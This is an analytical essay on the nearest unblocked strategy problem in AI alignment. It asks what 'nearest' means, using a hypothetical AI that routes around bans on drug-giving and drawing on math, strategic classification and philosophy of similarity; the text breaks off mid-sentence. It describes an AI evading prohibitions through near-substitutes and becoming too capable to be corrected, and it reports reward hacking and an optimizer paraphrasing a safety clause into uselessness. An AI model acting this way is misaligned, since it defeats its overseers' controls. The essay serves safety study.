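# What "nearest" means in the nearest unblocked strategy problem: human categories of prohibition and an optimizer's search

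## What does the nearest unblocked strategy argument say?

The nearest unblocked strategy problem is a predicted difficulty with controlling AI systems by prohibition. When people forbid something that a system has done, or that they expect it to do, the system turns to the best option still allowed, which may be nearly the same thing. For example, programmers who forbid a system to give people heroin may next find it planning to give them cocaine.

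The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described the problem on Arbital, a website project that ended in 2017. According to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, the team behind the forum LessWrong has since moved Arbital's public pages there. LessWrong's *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles* dates the pages on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want) to roughly 2015–2017.

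In this argument, an optimizer is any process that searches among options for one that scores high on some measure, such as a chess program comparing moves or a firm looking for its most profitable product. An option's payoff is its score on that measure, regardless of what people think of it. The option space is everything the optimizer could choose, including plans no person has thought of. A ban is a prohibition, which people can write as a rule, build into the scoring as a penalty, or instil through training. A patch is a ban that people add after seeing unwanted behaviour. The replacement is the option the optimizer picks once a ban has taken away its first choice.

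In Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, Yudkowsky argues roughly as follows. If a decision criterion ranks some option X highest, people may add a penalty P that they think covers everything inside X. The next-best option then "may be a very similar thing", the one that most resembles X without triggering P.

The machine needs no ill will for this to happen. In an earlier draft titled "Nearest Unblocked Neighbor", kept in the page's edit history on LessWrong, Yudkowsky stresses that the agent has no hidden wish for the forbidden thing. He compares it to a neutral genie, which obeys the English wording of its goals, neither loves nor hates the person who gives them, and does not care what that person had in mind. If the genie's top-ranked plan is an X and the programmer forbids X, the genie turns to the next plan, which is "not technically an X" but shares some of what made X objectionable.

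### The happiness example

Some early proposals for safe AI gave the system the goal of making people happy. Bill Hibbard, for example, suggested training an AI on pictures of smiling people and giving it the goal of making humans smile. Arbital's *Edge instantiation* recounts Yudkowsky's objection that the system would fill the reachable universe with microscopic smiley faces, because more faces fit if each one is smaller.

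The nearest unblocked strategy argument sets aside that sort of objection, and several others. He supposes that programmers have given an AI a utility function (a rule that assigns every outcome a payoff) that scores happiness, defined as a state of human brains. He also assumes that the AI will not simply build tiny blissful brains, that the programmers can see its plans before it acts, and that it neither deceives them nor stops them from editing its goals.

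At first the AI organizes files, tells funny jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. The programmers are encouraged, so they improve it and add computing power. This gives it more options, including giving people heroin, and it starts planning to do so. The programmers notice in time and attach a penalty of 100 utilons (an invented unit of payoff) to any event that falls under "the AI administers heroin to humans".

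The AI gets slightly smarter and plans to give people cocaine. The programmers go through the official schedule of prohibited drugs and penalize cocaine, marijuana and the rest. The AI gets slightly smarter again and considers researching a new happiness drug that is not on any list. The programmers eventually find a category broad enough to end the research, and penalize the AI for forcibly administering any psychoactive drug to humans. The AI's best plan is now to build a separate system that administers heroin, since the AI itself would not be administering it. The programmers widen the penalty to cover machines in general, and the AI plans to pay humans to do it. The programmers try penalizing all involuntary administration of happiness-producing drugs, whether by humans or AIs, but have to amend that penalty so that the AI does not try to shut down the nicer parts of psychiatric hospitals.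 The AI then turns to an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily, and the programmers penalize AIs for persuading humans to use drugs.

The AI then goes back to helping landladies with their garbage. But its intelligence keeps growing until nobody can edit it against its will, and then it notices an option that no penalty covers. It could alter human brains to produce extremely high levels of their own opiates, and look after the twitching bodies to keep them happy.

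Yudkowsky also puts the story in symbols. Let $U_i$ be the AI's preferences in round $i$, and $X_i$ the best outcome it can reach under them. The humans find $X_i$ undesirable, so they add a penalty $P_i$, which gives $U_{i+1} = U_i + P_i$. The AI's behaviour then seems acceptable until its option space grows. The best outcome under the new preferences becomes $X_{i+1}$, which closely resembles $X_i$ but differs just enough to avoid the penalty. The humans add another penalty, $P_{i+1}$, and the cycle repeats.

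Some replacements in the story, like the hired humans, follow a patch at once. Others, like cocaine, appear only after the AI has become more capable, so its behavior is acceptable for a while and the patch seems to have worked. Yudkowsky worries that developers who fix the visible problems in today's system may therefore learn very little about whether a much more capable version will be safe. This is also one reason he would rather have AI systems choose from approved categories than from everything that isn't forbidden.

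He grants that the scenario need not end in disaster. If the AI kept checking new kinds of plans with its users indefinitely, hid nothing from them and let them correct it, they could keep catching the bad ideas, but he would not want to rely on that. The LessWrong draft says more bluntly that programmers clever enough to get all those safeguards right would hardly be foolish enough to tell an AI to maximize happiness.

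### When the argument applies

Yudkowsky lists three preconditions, and it helps to look at cases where one of them is missing.

The argument applies only if the AI chooses actions for their consequences, or runs some other search that, when X is blocked, can find a similar X′ that meets the criterion that led to X. In the story, heroin ranked highest because it produces a certain state in the brain, and cocaine produces a similar one. A program that prints replies from a fixed list doesn't look for a substitute when one reply is deleted. People do search for substitutes, and Arbital briefly describes businesses that obey only the letter of the law and often respond to a new prohibition with a practice that barely escapes it.

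The search also has to cover a rich domain, a set of options too large and varied for people to list every relevant alternative. Alignment Forum's *Rich domain* treats richness as a matter of degree, relative to human intelligence. A domain is rich to the extent that people cannot search it for all the best strategies and cannot easily use its known mechanics to prove that some event is impossible or some goal is out of reach.

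Yudkowsky uses tic-tac-toe as a contrast case. Suppose someone bans a player from taking the centre square. The centre lies on four of the eight winning lines, each corner on three and each remaining square on two. With only nine squares, anyone can check that no other square does the centre's job while escaping the definition of "centre", so the ban covers exactly what its author meant. A ban on heroin can't be checked this way, because nobody can go through every chemical, device and scheme that does the same job.

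This is true of tic-tac-toe only as pure mathematics. Yudkowsky, in *Logical game*, uses "logical" for games whose board and rules make up the entire universe, and by that standard logical chess is not a rich domain while real-world chess is. A real player has other ways to win, and Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists many: annoy the opponent, bribe them with candy, drug them, shoot them, switch the pieces when they look away, pay off the referees, or sabotage the cameras so that the opponent appears to have cheated. A ban on any one of these leaves the others in place. Yudkowsky thinks almost every real problem is like this, or could be for all anyone knows, because most things in the world are entangled with many other things.

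The remaining precondition is that nobody has given the AI an exact specification of what people value. A chess program, by contrast, doesn't need endless patches, even though logical chess has far too many positions for a human player to pick out winning moves with certainty. Its makers can state exactly which final positions count as a win and let the program search for those. Yudkowsky then imagines a very early program that is bad at this search and keeps throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board for strange reasons. If its makers forbid that, it might well throw the queen onto the left edge for the same reasons.

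He argues that human values have no equivalent of checkmate. People have short words for what they want to rule out, such as "poisonous", but the boundaries of those categories are very complicated. If programmers could convey everything they care about, it would be enough to tell an AI to produce happiness, but not in any low-value way. In this literature, a problem is "patch-resistant" if simple fixes tend to make it reappear somewhere else, and LessWrong's entry on the term ties it to the current state of the art. Someone can therefore call the nearest unblocked strategy problem patch-resistant and still believe that an AI with full coverage of human values would mostly escape it, as long as they also think nobody yet knows how to build one.

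Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied beneath the Arbital page that the concern seemed basically sensible, but he doubted it described anything people would build. He wrote that a system that maximizes some explicit target minus an ad hoc penalty "looks totally doomed", and he took the argument as a reason to abandon such designs. Yudkowsky suggested that they really disagreed about whether advanced AI systems would maximize anything over a rich space. He thought they would. He expected Christiano to offer agents that act on human approval as a counterexample, and he bet that these would turn out to maximize too once someone worked out the design.

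Christiano's doubt applies most strongly to penalties that programmers write by hand, but the argument does not depend on those. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, credit Yudkowsky and extend the problem to neural networks trained on human feedback, whose restraints are themselves learned. They imagine a system that has learned both to be honest and to make as much money as possible, and that can find a wide range of new ways to make money. If its learned version of honesty differs even slightly from the human one, some of those ways will probably fit its version but be dishonest by human standards.

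### From "next best" to "very similar"

Yudkowsky's definition joins two claims. The first, about ranking, is that if an optimizer always finds the best available option and people ban that option, it will choose the next best one still available. This is true by definition. If $S$ is the option space, $U$ is the payoff and $B$ is the set of options that the ban covers, the ban changes the optimizer's choice from the $x$ in $S$ with the highest $U(x)$ to the $x'$ in $S$, but outside $B$, with the highest $U(x')$.

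The other claim is that $x'$ will be much like $x$. This doesn't follow from the ranking claim, which compares the payoffs of options and not how alike they are. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that heroin scores 100, an elaborate scheme with no drugs in it scores 97, and cocaine scores 95. If heroin is banned, the scheme wins, although cocaine is much more like heroin. Yudkowsky hedges in his definition, writing that the new optimum "may be" very similar to the old one, but in his summary of the happiness story he writes that it is very similar.

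In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, Stuart Armstrong argues that the behaviour replacing a banned one will be "very similar in form, and maybe just as dangerous". He reasons that the AI attempted the banned behaviour, so that behaviour probably had a high value, and other high-value behaviours are therefore likely to be close to it. This seems right wherever a small change to a plan makes only a small change to its payoff, as with swapping one opiate for another. But it shows only that some good options are nearby. The best remaining option might still be elsewhere, and a richer option space contains more distant candidates as well as more nearby ones.

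One of Yudkowsky's own cases shows how loosely "nearest" can fit. In Arbital's version of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, someone tells an AI to fill a cauldron and it floods the workplace. They add a rule against moving more than 50 kilograms of material. The AI stays within the limit but builds agents that build further agents, which flood the workplace. The page classes this as a nearest unblocked neighbour. The outcome is the same, but the plan has changed from pouring too much water to building other agents. The page predicts that the new optimum will be at another weird extreme, which is a weaker claim than that it will be close to the old one. Reports on current systems also leave open how close the new strategy will be. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) finds that AI agents often escalate when someone closes one avenue for cheating, and an escalation need not look much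 like what came before it.

If the replacement resembles the banned strategy, people writing the next ban can look among similar strategies and have a fair chance of finding it before the optimizer does. But that search may miss a replacement that is simply the next highest scorer.

Each option in the happiness sequence is close to heroin in a different respect, even though the sequence seems a clear run of near misses. Switching to cocaine changes the chemical but not the act. Paying humans still involves heroin, but someone else administers it. The advertising campaign drops the force, which many people would have called the worst part. The final option involves no drug, only opiates that the brain makes itself. A pharmacologist might consider that very close to heroin, while a lawyer who drafts drug laws might not. For the AI, it is just the highest-scoring option still available. The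 prediction that the replacement will be similar therefore depends on whose measure of similarity is used.

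## Nearest in what sense?

Descriptions of the nearest unblocked strategy problem seldom settle on one meaning of "nearest". On Arbital, the new plan is the "most similar thing" to the old one, makes the "minimum adjustment necessary" to escape the penalty, and "fits the same criterion" as the old plan. In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, Armstrong expects a strategy "as close as possible" to the banned one. These phrases draw on at least five kinds of nearness, and an option can be very close in one sense and far away in another.

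### Five kinds of nearness

Two options are near in payoff if the optimizer scores them about the same, even if they have nothing else in common. If the score is the money made, running a bakery and committing a burglary score the same when each brings in $5,000. This is the only kind of nearness that affects the choice of an optimizer that always takes the highest-scoring option.

Two options are near in form when their descriptions are similar. We can compare two written plans by counting the edits needed to turn one text into the other. Chemists score the similarity of two molecules from 0 to 1 by comparing their structural fragments. A written ban works mostly on form, because it picks out options by describing them.

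Two options are near in causes and effects if they work the same way and lead to the same results. A nurse with a syringe and a machine with a pump look different, but if both deliver the same dose of heroin, the same things happen in the patient's brain.

Nearness in search steps depends on where the optimizer is and which moves it can make. A program that improves a plan one phrase at a time may need hundreds of changes to reach a very different plan. Counting steps isn't useful for a program that scores every item on a list, since it can move directly from any item to any other.

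Finally, people judge an option to be near a banned one if they would call the two the same in the respect that prompted the ban. *Distance Functions are Hard*, a post on LessWrong's sister site about failed attempts to define such measures, warns that such a distance is probably "inherently value-laden", so defining it is about as hard as telling an AI what people value. Commenters objected that face recognition systems already learn useful distances between pictures of faces. The post's author agreed that learned distances solve some practical problems, but thought that researchers who reduce a philosophical problem to "find the right distance" have often made no progress.

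### Six ways to raise reported happiness

Suppose an optimizer has the job of raising the happiness that people report, and that it has six options, with made-up payoffs.

| Option | Payoff |
|---|---|
| A. Give people heroin | 100 |
| B. Give people an opioid that the ban does not name | 98 |
| C. Stimulate the brain's pleasure centres electrically | 97 |
| D. Show people flattering media | 70 |
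| E. Cure a disease | 60 |
| F. Hold good parties | 40 |

If people ban heroin by name, the optimizer takes B, another opioid, which is only 2 points worse. B is also near in causes and effects, because opioids act on the same receptors in the brain. Finding it takes few search steps, since most of the old plan still works with a different supply. Most people who wanted heroin banned would say they meant to ban things like B too. Whether B is near in form depends on the opioid. Morphine's molecule is very similar to heroin's, but fentanyl's isn't. So even in the easiest case, B is not always near in all five senses.

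If people then ban all opioids, the optimizer takes C, at 97. C looks very different from heroin, since it uses electrodes and surgeons in place of a drug. It is also many steps from heroin for an optimizer that changes its plan bit by bit. But C is closer to heroin in its causes and effects than it looks. In the 1950s, James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would work persistently for electrical stimulation of certain brain areas. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* treats this discovery as the start of research on the brain's reward system. The review *Heroin and its metabolites* reports that heroin facilitates this self-stimulation in rats, which suggests that the drug and the electrode act on overlapping circuits.

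C also has a human precedent. *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* describes an experiment, published in 1963, in which a Tulane University group implanted electrodes in eight structures in a 35-year-old man's brain. They labelled each electrode "rewarding" or "aversive" and gave him a lever and a button to activate them. The article treats this as a clear case of mind control, so at least some people would put C with heroin, or consider it worse. But the payoff of 97 is an assumption. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* reports that the drug L-DOPA, which causes surges of dopamine in the brain, doesn't raise people's ratings of their own pleasure, and that such surges track wanting a drug more closely than liking it. So a person might press the lever all day and still not report being happy.

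If people ban all drugs and all brain interventions, the optimizer's best remaining option is D, at 70. D is not near in payoff, since it loses 30 points, or in form, since it works through what people see and believe instead of acting directly on their reward circuits. It may still be near in search steps, because an optimizer that already writes messages to people may reach flattery in fewer steps than heroin. People would probably disagree about how similar the two are. Someone who opposed heroin because it makes people feel good without making their lives better may see flattery as a mild form of the same thing, while someone who was worried about overdoses may not object to it.

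If people ban D too, the optimizer switches to curing a disease, which is what they would have wanted from the start. That option scores 10 points below flattery. The payoffs don't separate the options people like from those they don't.

Nearness also depends on which option a replacement is compared with. Measured against the option just before it, each replacement loses 2 points, then 1, then 27. Measured against heroin, the losses are 2, 3 and 30. With other kinds of distance the difference can be much larger, as *Distance Functions are Hard* shows with an example from mathematics. Suppose someone has a long proof and wants to collect every proof that uses the same ideas. They decide to include anything they can reach through a series of small edits that each leave the proof valid. But if an entirely different one-line proof exists, they can add that line to the end and then delete the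 old proof a little at a time, until what remains has nothing in common with the original. A series of patches can likewise carry an optimizer away from heroin, even though each plan is close to the one before.

### Similar form, different effect

People who draft bans often have to rely on the form of an option, so it would help to know how often options with similar descriptions also have similar effects. Medicinal chemists have counted how often similar molecules have similar effects. They call a pair of similar compounds with a large difference in potency an activity cliff (Stumpfe, Hu and Bajorath, 2020, *Advances in exploring activity cliffs*).

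*PAD4-DB* (Tarhouni, Bayoudh and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,093 compounds that inhibit PAD4, an enzyme that drug developers target in cancer and inflammatory disease. It reports 12,071 pairs of these compounds with a structural similarity of at least 0.8. Only 94 of those pairs (0.78%) differed in potency by a factor of 100 or more, compared with about 1,225 expected if potency were unrelated to structure. So structural similarity is usually a good guide to potency among these compounds.

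But when they shuffled the potencies only within families of compounds built on the same core structure, the expected number of pairs was about 101, almost the number they had found. So the smoothness came largely from compounds in the same family having similar potency, not from chemistry in general. The share of compounds with at least one cliff also varies widely by target, from 7% to 52% in *Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs*, which uses a looser threshold of a tenfold difference.

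Heroin has close chemical relatives that differ sharply in strength. Heroin, morphine and 6-MAM, a compound the body makes from heroin, differ only in one or two small chemical groups. *Heroin and its metabolites* describes an experiment by Hubner and Kornetsky on how much each drug changed the level of stimulation that rats would work for. 6-MAM was as potent as heroin and about 40 times as potent as morphine. A list of similar molecules would group all three together, but an optimizer choosing among them at a fixed dose would separate morphine from the other two.

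This problem also arises in text. *SPLICE* (2026) describes tests of a program that rewrites a language model's instructions to raise the model's score on a task. One clause told the model to escalate certain snippets of text, but breaking that rule raised the score. In one condition, the program kept the clause but reworded it in 316 of 372 candidate prompts, and the model then escalated just 0.1% of the snippets that should have triggered the rule.

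In another condition, the program was told not to edit the clause. This helped a little. The program never deleted the clause, compared with 223 deletions in a condition without that instruction, and it kept the exact wording in 27.2% of candidates, compared with 1.8%. But in the other candidates it paraphrased the clause in ways that made it useless, and with the final prompt the model complied in only 1.4% of cases. Anyone who checked only whether the clause was still in the prompt would have missed the failure.

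### How much a ban can cost the optimizer

One piece of mathematics connects distance with payoff. Suppose that someone has chosen a way to measure distance between options, and that payoff never changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance. Let $x$ be the optimizer's best option, which people have just banned, and let $y$ be the closest option still allowed, at distance $d$ from $x$. Then

$$U(y) \ge U(x) - Ld.$$

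The best allowed option scores at least as high as $y$, so it scores at least $U(x) - Ld$. It can't score more than $U(x)$, because $x$ was the best option overall. The ban therefore lowers the optimizer's score by between 0 and $Ld$.

For example, suppose distance measures difference in form, $L$ is 10, and the closest opioid still allowed is half a unit from heroin. The optimizer can still score at least 95 points after the ban. Banning a single molecule while allowing very similar ones keeps $d$ small, so the optimizer loses very little.

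Reem, Reich and De Pierro (2019), in *Stability of the optimal values under small perturbations of the constraint set*, prove a more general version. They let the set of allowed options change in any way, and define the distance between the old and new sets as the farthest that any option in either set lies from the other set. The best payoff then changes by at most $L$ times that distance. Their proof assumes very little about how the distance between options is measured, and it can even be longer in one direction than in the other. They also show that the payoff has to be smooth in a fairly strong sense. In one of their examples, the payoff has no jumps but gets steeper without limit, and an arbitrarily small change in the allowed set still moves the best payoff from 0 to 1.

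So any of the five kinds of nearness could serve as the distance, but the bound is more useful for some than for others. If distance means difference in payoff, $L$ is 1 and the bound only restates that $y$ scores $d$ less than $x$. If distance means difference in human judgement, there may be no workable $L$, because people may regard injections of heroin and morphine as practically the same offence although heroin is much stronger.

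The bound also doesn't determine where the replacement is. Suppose people have banned A and B by name, and the remaining options include a weaker opioid, half a unit away from heroin, with a payoff of 95.5. The bound still holds, because this opioid scores more than 95. But the optimizer chooses electrical stimulation, which has a payoff of 97 and might be 8 units away. The nearby opioid guarantees that the ban lowers the optimizer's payoff only slightly, and the optimizer loses even less by choosing the more distant option.

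Reem and his co-authors make the same point about location with a curve that reaches its lowest value at both ends of an interval. If the interval slides slightly to the left, the lowest value stays the same, but only the left end still reaches it. An optimizer that had settled at the right end would have to move all the way across to reach the lowest point.

Reem and colleagues note that if the payoff is continuous and the space of options is suitably bounded, a small enough change in the allowed set leaves the new best options close to old best ones. The bound shows roughly how small the change must be. Suppose every option outside the opioids scores at least $g$ points less than heroin. If $Ld$ is smaller than $g$, the best allowed option must score more than anything outside the opioids, so it must be an opioid. In the example $g$ is 3, because electrical stimulation scores 97. With $L$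 at 10, the closest opioid still allowed would have to be less than 0.3 units from heroin to guarantee that the optimizer chooses an opioid.

This makes a more capable system's replacements harder to predict. As the option space grows, the best option outside the opioids cannot get worse, so $g$ can shrink but not grow as long as heroin remains the best option overall.

The calculation assumes that a ban removes some options and leaves the payoffs of the others alone. That is fair for a written rule, but a trained system may learn a penalty that spreads to similar options. A commenter on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* suggested that if a system learns a fairly smooth function from actions to rewards, actions close to a heavily penalized one will get similar penalties and look like poor choices. If a ban on heroin also took 20 points off B, for example, B would fall to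 78 and the optimizer would choose electrical stimulation instead. Smoothness can therefore push the replacement away from the banned option as well as keep it close, though the commenter didn't know whether penalties would still spread this way in much more powerful systems.

### When moving has a price

So far, the optimizer has faced no penalty for changing its plan. Strategic classification, a branch of machine learning, studies people who alter what they present to a decision rule to get a better result. It puts an explicit penalty on such changes, which gives "nearest" a precise meaning.

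*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school might use the number of books at home to predict who will succeed. But once parents know this, they can fill the attic with books nobody reads.

They model this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule $f$ that gives each possible applicant $+1$ for acceptance or $-1$ for rejection. Contestant starts at $x$ and can move to any other point $y$ at a cost $c(x,y)$, and chooses the point that maximizes

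$$f(y) - c(x,y).$$

Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection. If staying put costs nothing, Contestant stays at $x$ when the rule already accepts $x$. Otherwise, Contestant moves to the lowest-cost point that the rule accepts if the cost is less than 2, and stays at $x$ if it is 2 or more.

In this model the replacement is the nearest unblocked one, as long as distance means cost to the person who moves. Every accepted point is equally good, so Contestant only has to compare costs. In the happiness example, moving costs nothing and the allowed options have different payoffs, so the optimizer only has to compare payoffs. Both cases fit one formula if the optimizer maximizes $U(y) - c(x,y)$. Suppose switching to the weaker opioid, which has a payoff of 95.5, costs 1 point, while switching to electrical stimulation costs 10. The opioid then scores 94.5 and the electrodes 87, so the optimizer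 stays close to heroin. If switching costs nothing, it chooses the electrodes.

The cost can follow any of the other kinds of nearness, or none of them. In one common type of cost function, Hardt and his co-authors give every state a price and charge only for the increase, so going from 50 books to 100 costs whatever 50 more books cost. In their spam example, removing a link to malware changes very little text but has a high cost, because the spammer loses most of the point of sending the message. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) describes a cost function that "completely dictates" which actions are rational.

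For cost functions of this type, Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to choose a nearly optimal rule. Jury works out how far people are willing to move and raises the bar by that much. If parents would spend up to the price of 100 books on a place, a school that wants families who already had 100 should ask for 200. Jury also gains nothing by distinguishing between states that people can switch between for free. A question about the colour of the bookcase is useless if paint costs nothing. Similarly, a ban on one opioid has almost no effect if it leaves out another that is just as effective and just as easy to get. For cost functions in general, Hardt and colleagues prove that even closely approximating the best rule is computationally intractable under standard assumptions.

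"Strategic Classification" tests its decision rule on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a rough estimate of how hard each change would be for a spammer to make. The rule was more accurate than a standard classifier even when spammers gamed the system only a little and when the estimates were far off.

In the model in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026), the costs of changing different features add up, so people change whichever feature raises their score most per unit of cost. But *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) cites field evidence that some real people put effort into changes in the wrong direction, although the usual model assumes that they know the rule perfectly.

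The easiest way to cross a threshold may be cheating or honest work. In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025), people can manipulate their score, really improve, or do nothing. Improving takes more effort but tends to raise the score further. Suppose someone is just below the pass mark and studying would guarantee a pass. They will still cheat if the chance that cheating fails is smaller than the extra effort of studying, measured in units where a pass is worth 1.

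In the model in *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026), cheating and honest effort raise the visible score by the same amount per unit, so in a one-off test nobody has a reason to choose honest effort if cheating has a lower unit cost. Repeated tests change the incentives, because people keep part of any skill they gain through honest effort. Even then, people never choose honest effort if $(1-\beta\gamma)c^+ > c^-$, where $c^+$ is the unit cost of honest effort, $c^-$ that of cheating, $\beta$ the weight people put on the next period and $\gamma$ the share of skill they keep. With $\beta$ and $\gamma$ both at 0.9, this rules out honest effort only if its unit cost is more than about five times that of cheating. Which of the two actions is nearer can therefore depend on whether someone plans ahead.

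Developers can also deliberately limit how far an AI system moves, but they have to decide which kind of change to limit. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two common methods. A KL penalty grows as a model's probabilities of giving various answers drift from those of a reference model during training. An edit budget limits how much a program may change a prompt. Only the KL penalty directly limits the change in behaviour. An edit budget limits changes to the prompt's text, so someone still has to test what the edits do. In *SPLICE*, changing a few words was enough to disable a rule.

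### What each step of the argument needs

Yudkowsky's argument uses different kinds of nearness at different steps. The claim that the optimizer will go to the next-best option needs only payoff.

The claim that the new plan fits the criterion that promoted the old one is about causes and effects. Arbital expresses the same idea when it describes the new option as "strategically mostly equivalent" to heroin. The claim is most likely to be true when high scores come mainly from one mechanism, such as direct action on the brain's reward circuits. A and C then belong together, even though they look nothing alike. The claim gets weaker as there are more ways to score well, such as flattery, which also raises reported happiness but by a different mechanism.

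For the new plan to be the smallest adjustment that escapes the penalty, it has to be near in form or in search steps. This is the least secure part of the argument, because an optimizer that can reach every plan equally easily has no reason to prefer a small adjustment. The step holds only if moving farther lowers the optimizer's score, the search moves in small steps, or the gap $g$ is large enough to rule out distant alternatives. It fails when the ban on all opioids leads to electrical stimulation, but the people who wrote the ban are hardly better off.

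The new plan is a problem because people object to it for the same reasons as before. That objection is a human judgement and doesn't follow from any of the other steps, but it is reasonable to expect when people object to the very thing the payoff rewards. If they banned heroin because they don't want anyone's happiness to come from direct action on the brain, they will object to every option that scores well by acting directly on the brain, whatever it looks like. If they banned it because of dirty needles, the optimizer may well replace it with something they don't mind.

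The cycle of patches continues only if this step holds in each round, with the objection staying the same while the form can change. A search through the schedule of prohibited drugs, like the one in Yudkowsky's story, would probably find option B but would never find option C, because an electrode isn't a drug.

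## Why do people write prohibitions in familiar concepts?

Someone who objects to heroin because it acts directly on the brain's reward circuits could write a ban in those terms, and it would also cover an electrode that stimulates those circuits. But most people would write "heroin" or "drugs" instead, because they already have those concepts, and so does everyone who will have to obey or enforce the ban.

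Teachers ban phones in exams to stop pupils from getting answers from outside the room. An invigilator can spot a phone from across the hall, and pupils know what to leave in their bags. A ban on "anything that could supply answers" is closer to what the teachers care about, but the invigilator would have to think about every watch, water bottle and cough. The phone ban works well as long as phones are the only devices pupils use to get outside answers.

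### Where ordinary categories come from

In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues argued that everyday categories follow the way properties cluster in the world. *Ad hoc categories* (Barsalou, 1983) illustrates this with birds. Something with feathers is much more likely to fly and build nests than to swim and have gills, so people who recognize a bird can predict a lot about it. Ordinary categories group things that share many properties with each other and few with anything else.

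Rosch's group also studied how general these categories are. The same object is a piece of furniture, a chair and a kitchen chair. When asked to list properties at each level, people named few that all furniture shares, many that all chairs share, and only a few more for kitchen chairs. Rosch called the middle level the basic level. People usually name objects at this level and recognize them fastest at it. Which level is basic depends partly on what people know. The researchers had expected "maple" and "trout" to be basic for their American participants, but "tree" and "fish" were.

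Basic-level words suit a rule-writer because readers agree on nearly everything such a word covers without a test or an argument, and the things it covers usually share the property that worries the rule-writer. A fruit farmer who wants to keep flying animals off the trees can plan for birds, and this works as long as there are no bats.

### One word for a complicated region

On Arbital, Yudkowsky uses "poisonous" to show how much complexity a familiar word can hide. If every possible molecule is a point in a space, positioned by its structure, the harmless molecules fill a region he calls "very squiggly". Ethanol, the alcohol in wine, differs by only one carbon atom and two hydrogens from methanol, which can blind or kill in small amounts. Cyanide is also poisonous, but its structure resembles neither. People reduce this region to a single scale from harmless to poisonous, and the result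 feels simple because they have one word for it.

He suspects this is why an instruction like "do X, but not in some weird, low-value way" also feels simple. A machine that keeps coming up with new weird versions then seems to be perversely ignoring something obvious.

The word "poison" works because people can judge the outcome much more easily than the substance. In his 2008 blog post *Unnatural Categories*, Yudkowsky points out that nobody could sort hemlock and cyanide from carrots and water just by looking. You would have to give them to someone and see whether the person died. "Poison" therefore describes what a substance does to a human body. A reader objected that enough water or oxygen will kill too, so the word also depends on an unstated idea of a normal dose.

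The chemistry so far is complicated, but an experiment could settle any case. Yudkowsky then imagines two new poisons, one that destroys a kidney and another that destroys most of the brain but leaves enough for the body to keep breathing in a hospital. People would call the second poison fatal and the first merely dangerous, since a person can live with one kidney. Both poisons destroy an organ, and he argues that people draw the line there because they care far more about the brain.

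He calls a category "unnatural" if its boundary depends sensitively on the exact values of whoever draws it. "True happiness" is one of his examples. If electrodes permanently stimulate someone's pleasure centre, whether you call that person truly happy depends largely on whether you think that kind of pleasure is good. A ban on "false happiness" would therefore cover the electrodes for some readers and not for others, even if they agreed on every fact about the brain.

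In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky applies this to Hibbard's proposal to train an AI on human smiles. Hibbard had protested that a superintelligent machine would easily tell a human face from a microscopic smiley. Yudkowsky replied that Hibbard rejects the microscopic smiley because it isn't what he wants his AI to make. Someone sorting paintings might say that the Mona Lisa is obviously smiling, although she is only paint. People shift the boundary of a concept to suit their purpose so effortlessly that they don't notice the values involved. Yudkowsky thinks they therefore underestimate how hard it is to describe the concept or teach it by example.

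Another reader of *Unnatural Categories* explained why this causes so little trouble in ordinary conversation. People choose concepts to suit their surroundings, so two people who draw slightly different boundaries will usually pick out the same objects, because nothing around them falls between the two boundaries. If the surroundings change, they can form new concepts. A goal is different, because whoever pursues it may create things that do fall between the boundaries. Much the same is true of a ban in a rich domain.

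A later post, *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception*, disputes that values should shape categories so directly. It distinguishes wanting accurate predictions about the things you care about from wanting the categories themselves to have a certain shape. On this view, my values may lead me to ask about brains before kidneys, but the facts then determine where a useful boundary goes. That seems a fair correction to the poison example, but it doesn't help a rule-writer much, because a reader can't tell from a single word like "fatal" which question the writer was asking.

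### Similar in which respect?

A rule-writer might try to get around this by banning "heroin and anything similar". But the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that any two things are similar in some respect, so calling them similar tells us nothing until we know which respect is meant ("Seven Strictures on Similarity", early 1970s; published in French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance*, 2020).

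If we treat a property as the class of things that have it, as Goodman does, any two things share the same number of properties. With three objects, any two share two classes, the pair itself and the set of all three. With $n$ objects, any two share $2^{n-2}$ classes. Counting shared properties therefore makes every pair equally similar, and some pairs can be more similar than others only if we decide that some properties matter more.

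Which features matter depends on who is comparing and why. At an airport check-in desk, a bystander may notice the colour and shape of the bags, but the pilot cares about their weight and the owner about their destination. Goodman also describes three glasses, two of colourless liquid and one of red. The two colourless ones look most alike, but one holds water and the other hydrochloric acid, while the red one holds water with vegetable dye. To a thirsty person, the two glasses of water are more alike because both are safe to drink.

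Once someone names the respect in which two things are similar, the word "similar" adds nothing. If two drugs are similar in being opioids, they are both opioids. A ban on "anything similar to heroin" therefore either leaves the respect open or amounts to a ban on a specific property, which the rule-writer still has to find.

Goodman's sixth stricture shows why there may be no such property to find. Take three discs, one half red and half blue, one half blue and half yellow, and one half yellow and half red. Any two of them share a colour, but no colour appears on all three. Past offences may likewise resemble one another without any one feature being common to all of them. *It Simply Does Not Add Up* makes the related argument that there is no good way to add up similarities in different respects, although philosophers often treat overall similarity as such a total.

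Goodman didn't deny that people compare things usefully every day. He thought such judgements were clear enough in a particular context and became hopelessly ambiguous outside it. The psychologist Amos Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, tried to describe how people make them. He represented each object as a set of features. If $a$ has the features $A$ and $b$ has the features $B$, then the similarity of $a$ to $b$ is

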